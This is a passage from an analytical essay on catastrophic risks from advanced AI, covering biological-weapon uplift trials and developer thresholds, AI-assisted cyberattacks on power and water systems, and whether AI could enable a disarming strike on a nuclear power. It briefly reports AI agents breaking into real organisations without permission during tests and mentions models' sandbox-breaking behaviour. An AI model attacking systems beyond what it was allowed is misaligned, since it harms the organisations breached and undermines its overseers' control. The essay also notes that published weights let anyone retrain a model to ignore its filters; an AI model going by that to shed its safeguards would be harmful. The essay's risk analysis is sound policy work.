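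Nobody has published such a repeat. The newest trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, tested only written plans. Novices had five hours to write one with help from either Reflection's model or a Chinese competitor, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave them material help, but the trial had few participants and one of them was an extreme outlier. Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

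### The developers' thresholds

AI companies can't wait for better trials before deciding how to release their models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. In November, the company reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2.

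The test results for Mythos 5.2, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, are mixed. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on an earlier Mythos model, points out that the earlier decision rested mostly on exercises with human participants in which the model showed poor judgement.

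Anthropic also reworded CB-2 during 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new threshold seems harder to meet, so a finding of "not reached" in November may be less reassuring than the same finding in January. Anthropic also said in June that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

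OpenAI uses a similar scale. It classifies a model as High in biology if the model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, and as Critical if the model lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process without humans. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High as a precaution since July 2025, and it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026.

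The companies rely on filters to stop dangerous use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's newest model blocks most biology research, and that organisations must apply for the less restricted one. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This doesn't prove the scientists were building weapons. Trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices do, but no published trial has measured how much it helps them in a laboratory. Filters are of little use once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then retrain the model to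 ignore the filters.

There is some evidence that AI can help design new viruses. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute tested 285 AI-designed viruses of a kind that infects only bacteria, and 16 of them worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, objects that the viruses weren't really novel, since the researchers had trained the AI on thousands of close relatives. Designing a virus that spreads among people and kills them would be much harder, and nobody could safely test the result.

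### The Munich exercise

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, asked senior officials at the Munich Security Conference to respond to a fictional attack in which an extremist group had used AI to engineer a virus. O'Prey and Teran report in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that the imagined pandemic caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

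Adevărul's *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea. Cum transformă inteligența artificială viitorul războaielor* recounts the scenario, in which doctors count 54,712 cases and 821 deaths in 13 countries at an early stage. A few weeks later there are more than 360,000 cases. A vaccine becomes available a little over a year after the outbreak is identified.

The exercise's designers chose these numbers rather than forecasting them. O'Prey and Teran call the scenario plausible in the near term, but the exercise simply assumed that an extremist group could make such a virus. The scenario's death toll would be larger than the usual estimate for the 1918 flu pandemic, but only about a quarter as large as a share of the population. It would be about a sixth of the direct deaths in the largest nuclear war Xia models.

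### Why armies gave them up

When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, he said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which were a military problem as well as a moral one.

One drawback of a pandemic as a weapon is that it takes time to spread, which by Schelling's test of speed makes it closer to a blockade than to a nuclear war. If each case infects two others and a round of infection takes five days, an outbreak takes about 50 days to grow from a thousand cases to a million. An army that faces invasion cannot wait that long, and the enemy's missiles would still work in the meantime.

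The delay also gives the victims time to respond. They can stop the disease without a cure by bringing the number of new infections per case below one. In 2003 health authorities contained SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, after about 8,000 cases and without a vaccine. SARS was easier to stop than COVID-19 because people with it were seldom very infectious before they felt ill. Regulators approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut that time to 100 days, and in June 2026 it rehearsed such a response with defence and health leaders, according to its *New models of health-defence collaboration*. AI could also help with the response. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million in government funding, is meant to speed up work on vaccines as well as prevent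 misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

A contagious weapon would probably also spread to the attacker's own population. A state could try to avoid retaliation by hiding its role, and this might well work, since governments still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. But secrecy wouldn't protect the state's own people from the disease.

Although the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, a state that already has nuclear weapons gains little from a contagious pathogen, which acts more slowly and cannot be controlled. A contagious pathogen makes more sense for a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care who they are. Such groups are rare, and so far they have been short of the skills that AI might provide.

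### Could a pathogen spare the attacker's side?

A pathogen that harmed only one ethnic group would remove much of this problem, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one. The British Medical Association warned in 1999 that such weapons might become possible within about ten years. In 2022 Russia accused American-funded laboratories in Ukraine of working on them but produced no convincing evidence.

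Human genetics makes it difficult to target a disease at one population. Noah Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Genetic Structure of Human Populations* (2002) that 93 to 95 percent of human genetic variation is among members of the same population. Variants that are common in one group usually occur in others. Suppose a disease killed only people with a variant carried by 80 percent of a target group of 50 million and 10 percent of the other 8 billion people in the world. It would threaten 40 million people in the target group and 800 million outside it. Drones that identify people by face or dress could be far more selective.

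Better AI might find combinations of genes that distinguish groups more clearly. A pathogen would then have to respond only to that combination, and keep doing so as it mutated and spread through millions of people.

Differences in immunity can separate populations much more sharply than genetic differences do. Smallpox, for example, devastated the Aztecs, while many of the Spanish were already immune. A state could try to create such a difference by vaccinating its own people before an attack. It would need a vaccine that worked against a disease no one had yet caught, and it would have to vaccinate millions of people without making foreign intelligence services suspicious.

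## Cyberattacks on the systems that keep people alive

Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack doesn't require a state to vaccinate its own people first, but it rarely kills anyone directly. It can shut down a pump or a substation, or block access to a hospital's records, and people then die if they needed that service and nothing replaces it in time. The number of deaths therefore depends heavily on how long the outage lasts.

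### From intrusion to harm

Attackers have to get into a network, gain control of the machines that run the physical equipment, and then cause a failure that the operators can't quickly reverse. Attacks on American infrastructure have mostly stopped early in this sequence. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article based on government documents, describes an attack on a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. The operators disconnected the hacked controller and ran the station by hand. Two months later, hackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. According to Hammer, no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

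American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. No public evidence shows how much of that infrastructure the hackers could shut down.

Hospitals have far less time to recover from an attack than a water utility with full tanks. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. After hackers attacked a London hospital trust's laboratory provider in 2024, the trust found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

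### Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had entered the networks of three power distributors months earlier. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A year later, a second attack cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both.

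The second attack may have had a more ambitious aim. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the hackers also tried to disable protective devices, so that restoring the power would damage equipment. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, a team with state backing and experience of Ukraine's grid tried to do lasting damage but only cut the power for an hour.

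After its full-scale invasion in 2022, Russia caused at least one more power outage in Ukraine with a cyberattack, but missiles and drones did nearly all the damage to the grid. In the spring of 2024 alone, they knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, around half of what Ukraine needs at its winter peak.

### How many people a blackout kills

Long blackouts from other causes give a better idea of what a successful cyberattack could do. People die when medical equipment at home stops, when heating or cooling fails, when they run generators indoors, or when an ambulance arrives late. Death certificates often don't mention the outage, so researchers usually compare total deaths with the number expected at that time of year. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell did this for New York City in *Lights Out* (2012) and found about 90 extra deaths during the August 2003 blackout.

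| Blackout | People without power | Average outage | Deaths | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | about 1 day | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 20 million | 42 hours | 246 to 700 | 7 to 20 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 84 days | about 3,000 | 11 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the others. For Texas, the lower death toll is the state's official count, the higher one is an estimate by BuzzFeed News, and the outage figures come from a University of Houston survey. For Puerto Rico, which lost its grid to Hurricane Maria, the death toll comes from a George Washington University study. The average outage covers only the period to the end of 2017 and comes from a household survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues, *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). That survey's own estimate was 4,645 deaths, with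 a range of about 800 to 8,500.

A winter storm or a hurricane kills people even where the power stays on, so these rates probably overstate the effect of losing power. However, in all three cases help could come from places that still had electricity. A much wider blackout would leave less help available, and the death rate would probably rise.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. At the rates in the table, such a blackout would kill 5,000 to 14,000 people. In a scenario of similar size by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, which Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises, 93 million people lose power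 and the economy loses up to a trillion dollars.

The lower estimate of the death toll at Hiroshima is 70,000. If a power outage caused ten deaths per million people per day, it would have to cover the whole United States for about three weeks to kill that many people.

### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

Some writers claim that a year-long national blackout would kill up to 90 percent of Americans. The figure goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a then-unpublished novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which a nuclear explosion high above the country disables its electronics and most of the population dies within a year. He asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on that threat, whether this was realistic. Graham answered that nobody had experience of such a loss, but he thought a basically rural economy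 could probably support about 30 million people, then a tenth of the population. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, later helped spread the 90 percent figure.

Graham's answer was a guess at how many people could live off the land without modern infrastructure. It wasn't based on a model of a blackout, and it makes little allowance for repairs, imports or foreign aid. It also concerned a nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse might damage all kinds of electronics, whereas a cyberattack would leave most trucks, generators and radios working.

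If the measured rates continued for a whole year, at ten deaths per million people per day, about 1.2 million Americans would die, or 0.4 percent. This is almost certainly too low, because Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from the mainland, and a nationwide blackout would leave no region with power to send such help. Water would be an early problem, since cities need electricity to pump and treat it. The true share is probably somewhere between 0.4 and 90 percent, and no real blackout has been large enough to narrow the range much.

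Keeping the power off for a year would also be extremely difficult. Attackers would probably have to destroy many large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or keep causing new failures while engineers repaired the old ones. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that rules out either approach. It concluded that the main constraint was the attacker's operational ability. That ability depends heavily on skilled labour, which AI might supply.

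### What AI systems can do now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result doesn't show how well it could attack the equipment.

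AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models exceeded that trend.

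These two networks were small and had no active defenders. AISI then built a harder one called Zero Energy, which simulates a research company, not a power station. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a run with the newer Astra model typically cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

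The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

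Evidence about industrial systems is more limited. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on such systems. Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered leading models succeeded in 18 to 32 percent. The models received information about their targets and did not carry out their plans. Frenos's business is protecting such systems.

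In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of the company's risk scale. It confirmed the rating in September. OpenAI's 2025 definition of this level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

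AI agents have also broken into real organisations without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations.

### The claim about classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had needed only hours to break into nearly all of the US government's classified systems. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The NSA declined to comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

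The public evidence for the claim is Warner's account of what Rudd told him in private, although an essay in Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says Rudd "confirmed" it. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports an unnamed official's more cautious version, in which Mythos identified some flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that the agencies were testing their own networks. The episode is decent evidence that Mythos finds flaws quickly, even in important systems, but it doesn't establish that the model took control of any of them.

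### A weapon that is hard to show

Cyber weapons can be much more selective than nuclear ones, but only if their damage stays confined to the intended targets. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli software that attacked Iran's nuclear programme around 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. It infected many other computers but did them little harm. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, some of it to Russian companies. Cutting the power is a poor way to target an army, because soldiers usually have generators and the old and the sick face the most danger.

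The effects of these cyberattacks are often reversible. This could help an attacker seeking concessions, who can offer to turn the power back on. But engineers may restore it first, as they did within six hours in Ukraine. Repairing a city after a nuclear attack would take far longer.

Nuclear weapons are also easier to use as a threat. A state can test a warhead or parade a missile, and its opponent still has no good defence. A state that reveals how it would black out a rival's capital gives the rival a chance to fix the vulnerability, but if it reveals nothing, the rival may not believe the threat. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay draw this contrast in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), which is mainly about hacking nuclear command and control.

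In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 software flaws unknown to the software's makers, along with the tools for exploiting them. The tools stayed usable for 6.9 years on average. AI may shorten that lifespan considerably, since Mythos has already found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

On the other hand, an attacker with AI might have so many ways in that it could reveal one and still attack through the others. If it has ten left, each with a 20 percent chance of still working when needed, and they fail independently, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will work. But a rival that reacted to the demonstration by disconnecting its control systems might close all ten at once.

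Secrecy helps an attacker avoid retaliation. In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, American air traffic, banks and the NSA. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence of a coordinated or malicious cause. But the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the events were "not a coincidence", according to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*. A government will find it hard to retaliate quickly if experts can't immediately agree on whether an attack has happened. It will also struggle to give in to demands from an attacker it can't identify.

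States use cyber weapons all the time, perhaps because the consequences have been limited. US Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Four former NSA directors said in March that the United States had not achieved deterrence in cyberspace, as Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) reports.

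### Does AI help the defender as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to Mythos Preview, which found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, more than 100 security experts objected that this would hurt defenders. Access to their own code and networks also gives defenders an advantage.

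However, using better AI to find flaws won't protect a water plant that nobody has time to update. Firefox can send an update to its users within days, but a water plant may have to interrupt its service to install one. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without IT staff. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70 percent of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic security requirements.

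Hurried repairs can cause outages too. Republic World's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* reports that officials said patches for flaws found by AI were a likely reason American flights were grounded in November. President Trump blamed very old equipment, and both may have contributed.

Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense found no fully automated AI attacks among the cyber extortion cases it analysed. The company counted about 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025, but the number had been rising since 2020, before attackers had today's AI models. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told the newspaper that defenders could win but that he didn't expect them to.

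## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A nuclear power that lost its electricity to a cyberattack would still have its missiles. An attacker that could destroy those missiles would gain far more than it could by adding to its own arsenal. Suppose a country with 1,700 deployed warheads faces a rival with 600. Destroying the 600 before launch would remove the threat of retaliation, and the country could then coerce its rival with the warheads it already had. If it built another 1,700 instead, the rival could still fire its 600 at the country's cities.

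Wealth and conventional strength have given the United States little power to make Russia or North Korea give up anything either country considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the problem on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Winter-Levy's explanation is that a dispute between nuclear powers depends mostly on which side is willing to run the greater risk.

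How much a country gains by leading in AI therefore depends on whether AI could disarm its nuclear rivals. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if it can't, the winner of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, will not "rule the world". If it can, the first nuclear power with AGI might soon be the only nuclear power.

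### Everything within half an hour

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists what a disarming strike requires. The attacker has to destroy the rival's missile silos, find and sink its submarines, and find and destroy its mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles by road. It also has to stop the rival from launching while the attack is on its way, and intercept whatever survives. The attacker's leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Bombers at their bases are also targets.

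An attacker would have to disable a country's nuclear forces almost all at once, because a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. An attacker that destroyed every American silo but missed one submarine would still face some 80 to 100 warheads, if the submarine carried 20 missiles with the usual four or five warheads each. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation against the real targets.

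The task varies greatly by country. Russia and China have silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, and the United States has all of these except mobile launchers. Britain relies only on four submarines and normally keeps one at sea, so an attacker would have to find a single vessel.

A disarming strike on Russia would use up much of the American arsenal. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, modelled one in 2001. Its *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* assigns between 1,124 and 1,289 warheads to the strike, with a total yield of about 300 megatons. That many warheads would be roughly two-thirds of the number the United States has deployed today.

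### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

If an attacker destroys each of n targets with probability q, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is qⁿ. With a 95 percent chance against each of ten submarines, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Expected survivors |
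|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 99% | 5% | 3 |
| 300 | 99.9% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 300 | 99.98% | 94% | 0.06 |

If each attempt is independent, an attacker that succeeds 99 times out of 100 has about a 5 percent chance of destroying all 300 targets. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it could fail no more than about once in 5,800 attempts.

Missile defence can stop some of the warheads that survive a first strike. If the victim launches 20 surviving warheads and the attacker's defences have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each one, two will get through on average. The chance that none gets through is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

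These calculations assume that failures are independent, but failures often have a common cause. Suppose the attacker finds all ten submarines by the same new method. The method has a 96 percent chance of working, in which case each submarine is destroyed with 99 percent probability. There is a 4 percent chance that the victim has secretly learned to defeat it, in which case all ten survive. The overall chance of destroying any given submarine is still 95 percent. But the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 87 percent, and the chance that all ten survive rises from about one in ten trillion to one in 25.

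Interceptor failures can also be correlated. A defence that stops 90 percent of warheads on average might have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 20 and a 10 percent chance of letting all 20 through because a decoy fools it. Correlation makes complete success more likely, but it also makes the worst failures far more likely. A leader who cares mainly about the worst case might therefore find the correlated plan less attractive, despite its better odds of complete success. The 4 percent would also be a guess about a secret countermeasure.

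### Silos and accurate warheads

Silos don't move, so destroying them depends mainly on accuracy, yield and reliability. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that better accuracy has made silos far more vulnerable. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. Better missile guidance and submarines' more exact knowledge of their own positions produced this improvement without modern AI.

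If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo and warheads fail independently, two have a 99 percent chance and three have a 99.9 percent chance. Aiming three at each of 200 silos would take 600 warheads and would have an 82 percent chance of destroying every silo. During the Cold War, planners could not keep adding warheads against a silo in this way, because one that exploded too far away to destroy the silo could still destroy the next warhead as it arrived. They called this problem fratricide. In a review of the pair's work, Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that accuracy removes most of this problem because modern warheads sometimes fail to work but hardly ever miss, and a warhead that never explodes does not endanger the next.

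Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accuracy could also reduce deaths. A very accurate low-yield weapon can explode close enough to destroy a silo without its small fireball touching the ground, which avoids most of the fallout. Pimpale thinks a strike with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of the tens of millions earlier planners expected, and that leaders have started wars that killed tens of thousands.

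He doesn't show how he arrived at tens of thousands, and the figure seems optimistic for an attack on Russia or China. The lowest-yield American weapons are bombs carried by aircraft, which would take hours to arrive and give up surprise. Low yields also work badly against launchers that have moved since anyone last saw them, because a small explosion covers a small area. An attacker who wants to destroy the whole arsenal may therefore have to use larger weapons and kill more people.

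Conventional weapons would avoid the nuclear taboo, but they have to hit a silo directly. Lieber and Press (2016) point out in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that the largest American bunker-busting bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. By the cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon's blast reaches about four times as far, so it can still destroy a silo if jamming or bad weather makes it miss slightly.

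In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American first strike on Russia and found that it could destroy the whole Russian arsenal. They also concede that, with enough time and motivation, many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy. China has since built more than 300 new silos, and an attacker has to hit every one even if it suspects that many are empty.

### What Ukraine did to Russia's bombers

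Bombers on the ground are easier targets than silos, since they stand on known airfields and a small explosive charge can ruin one. Ukraine showed this on 1 June 2025, when it attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled in on trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about 10. There is no agreed count, but satellite images support a number much closer to the American estimate.

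Before Ukraine attacked its bombers, Russia had maintained that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats Ukraine's decision to attack anyway as evidence that nuclear deterrence is failing more widely. Russia's threat did fail to protect the bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

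Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's bomber bases was not an attempt to disarm Russia. Even by Ukraine's own account, it hit only about a third of the cruise-missile bombers at Russia's main bases, and it didn't touch the submarines, silos or mobile launchers. Russia could therefore absorb the loss without fearing that it was about to lose the rest of its arsenal. An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to expect a very different reaction to its first attack. Human pilots also flew the drones over video links, with software as a backup, so the attack is stronger evidence about smuggling and planning than about AI.

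### Looking for submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Navies mostly listen for them instead, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Only low-pitched sounds travel far underwater, the sea bends and scatters them, and growing ship traffic adds noise.

Pimpale expects satellites to find submarines with radar and lidar. Radar can't penetrate the water, but under some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, could also find a stationary submarine. Pimpale estimates that it could reach 200 metres below the surface in clear weather, which would cover the depths where missile submarines usually operate.

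The physics makes 200 metres look very ambitious. Water absorbs and scatters light on the way down and again on the way back, so the share that returns from depth d is at most about

e^(−2kd)

where k describes how quickly the water dims the light. In clear open ocean, k is around 0.03 per metre for the best colours. About 0.25 percent of the light would return from 100 metres, and about six millionths from 200 metres, even if the submarine reflected all of it. In murky coastal water, with a k of 0.15, only about one part in ten trillion would return from 100 metres. Aircraft that map the seabed with lidar rarely see below about 70 metres, and they fly far closer to the water than a satellite does. Clouds cover roughly 70 percent of the ocean at any time, and Russian submarines can also hide under Arctic ice.

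AI would probably help most by combining weak signals from many sensors. Suppose ten million square miles (26 million square kilometres) of ocean are divided into about a million patches, ten of which contain a submarine. A sensor that raises a false alarm in one patch out of a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms on each sweep. Adding a second, independent sensor with the same error rate, and counting only the patches that both flag, would reduce that to about one. However, if each sensor detects 90 percent of the submarines, both will flag only 81 percent, so about two of the ten will escape. Accepting weaker signals would find more submarines but bring back many of the false alarms.

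An attacker has to keep tracking a submarine after finding it, because it moves while the weapon is on its way. At 20 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres after half an hour. Pimpale accepts that satellites would detect submarines only briefly and that underwater drones would have to do the continuous tracking. If each drone could hear a submarine 5 kilometres away, covering the same 26 million square kilometres would take about 330,000 drones. Following each submarine from port would take far fewer drones, but most long-endurance drones are much slower than a nuclear submarine, and the defender can patrol the waters around its own ports.

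The defender can add to the confusion cheaply. Winter-Levy mentions jamming and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own sensors and ships can protect them, so the attacker's drones would have to work in some of the best-guarded water in the world. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

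History gives some reason for caution about that forecast. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States was at times trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to realise how exposed they were, but it later built quieter ones and kept more of them near home. Ludvik notes that because navies keep their current abilities secret, the Cold War evidence leaves open how vulnerable submarines are now.

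### Trucks, radar satellites and chicken wire

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, and AI is well suited to looking for them because states already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so public photographs can be used to train software to recognize them. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and enough of them could watch a country almost continuously. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, according to Pimpale.

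The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press calculated how well modern sensors could cover North Korea's roads and found its launchers much more exposed than Iraq's had been. They acknowledge in a footnote that the result does not apply to Russia and China, which are far larger.

As with submarines, the difficulty grows with the time since the last sighting. A launcher that can travel in any direction at speed v for a time t could be anywhere in an area of

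A = π × (v × t)²

A launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres after 20 minutes. If it is about as fragile as a house, one 100-kiloton warhead covers about 32 square kilometres, so the attacker would need ten or so to be sure of destroying it. The attacker would need only two or three warheads if the delay were ten minutes, but about 40 if the launcher moved twice as fast for the full 20 minutes. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the area the attacker has to cover.

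AI might matter here even if it never improved a missile. Software that shortened the delay between sighting a target and striking it would let an attacker use fewer of its limited warheads. But the delay can't be shorter than the missile's flight time unless the attacker can redirect the missile in flight.

The countermeasures are old and cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels and under bridges, and build decoys that look and move like real launchers. With 100 launchers and 400 good decoys, an attacker must hit five times as many targets or work out which are real. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Most of this doesn't require AI as good as the attacker's. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, remarked that deterrence might depend on whether AI can detect launchers through chicken wire hung over a highway.

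Better radar will detect launchers under some kinds of netting, and decoys have to fool every sensor at once. Neither the attacker nor the defender can be confident of staying ahead, but this is a bigger problem for the attacker because it has to find every launcher.

### Warning, orders and a letter in a safe

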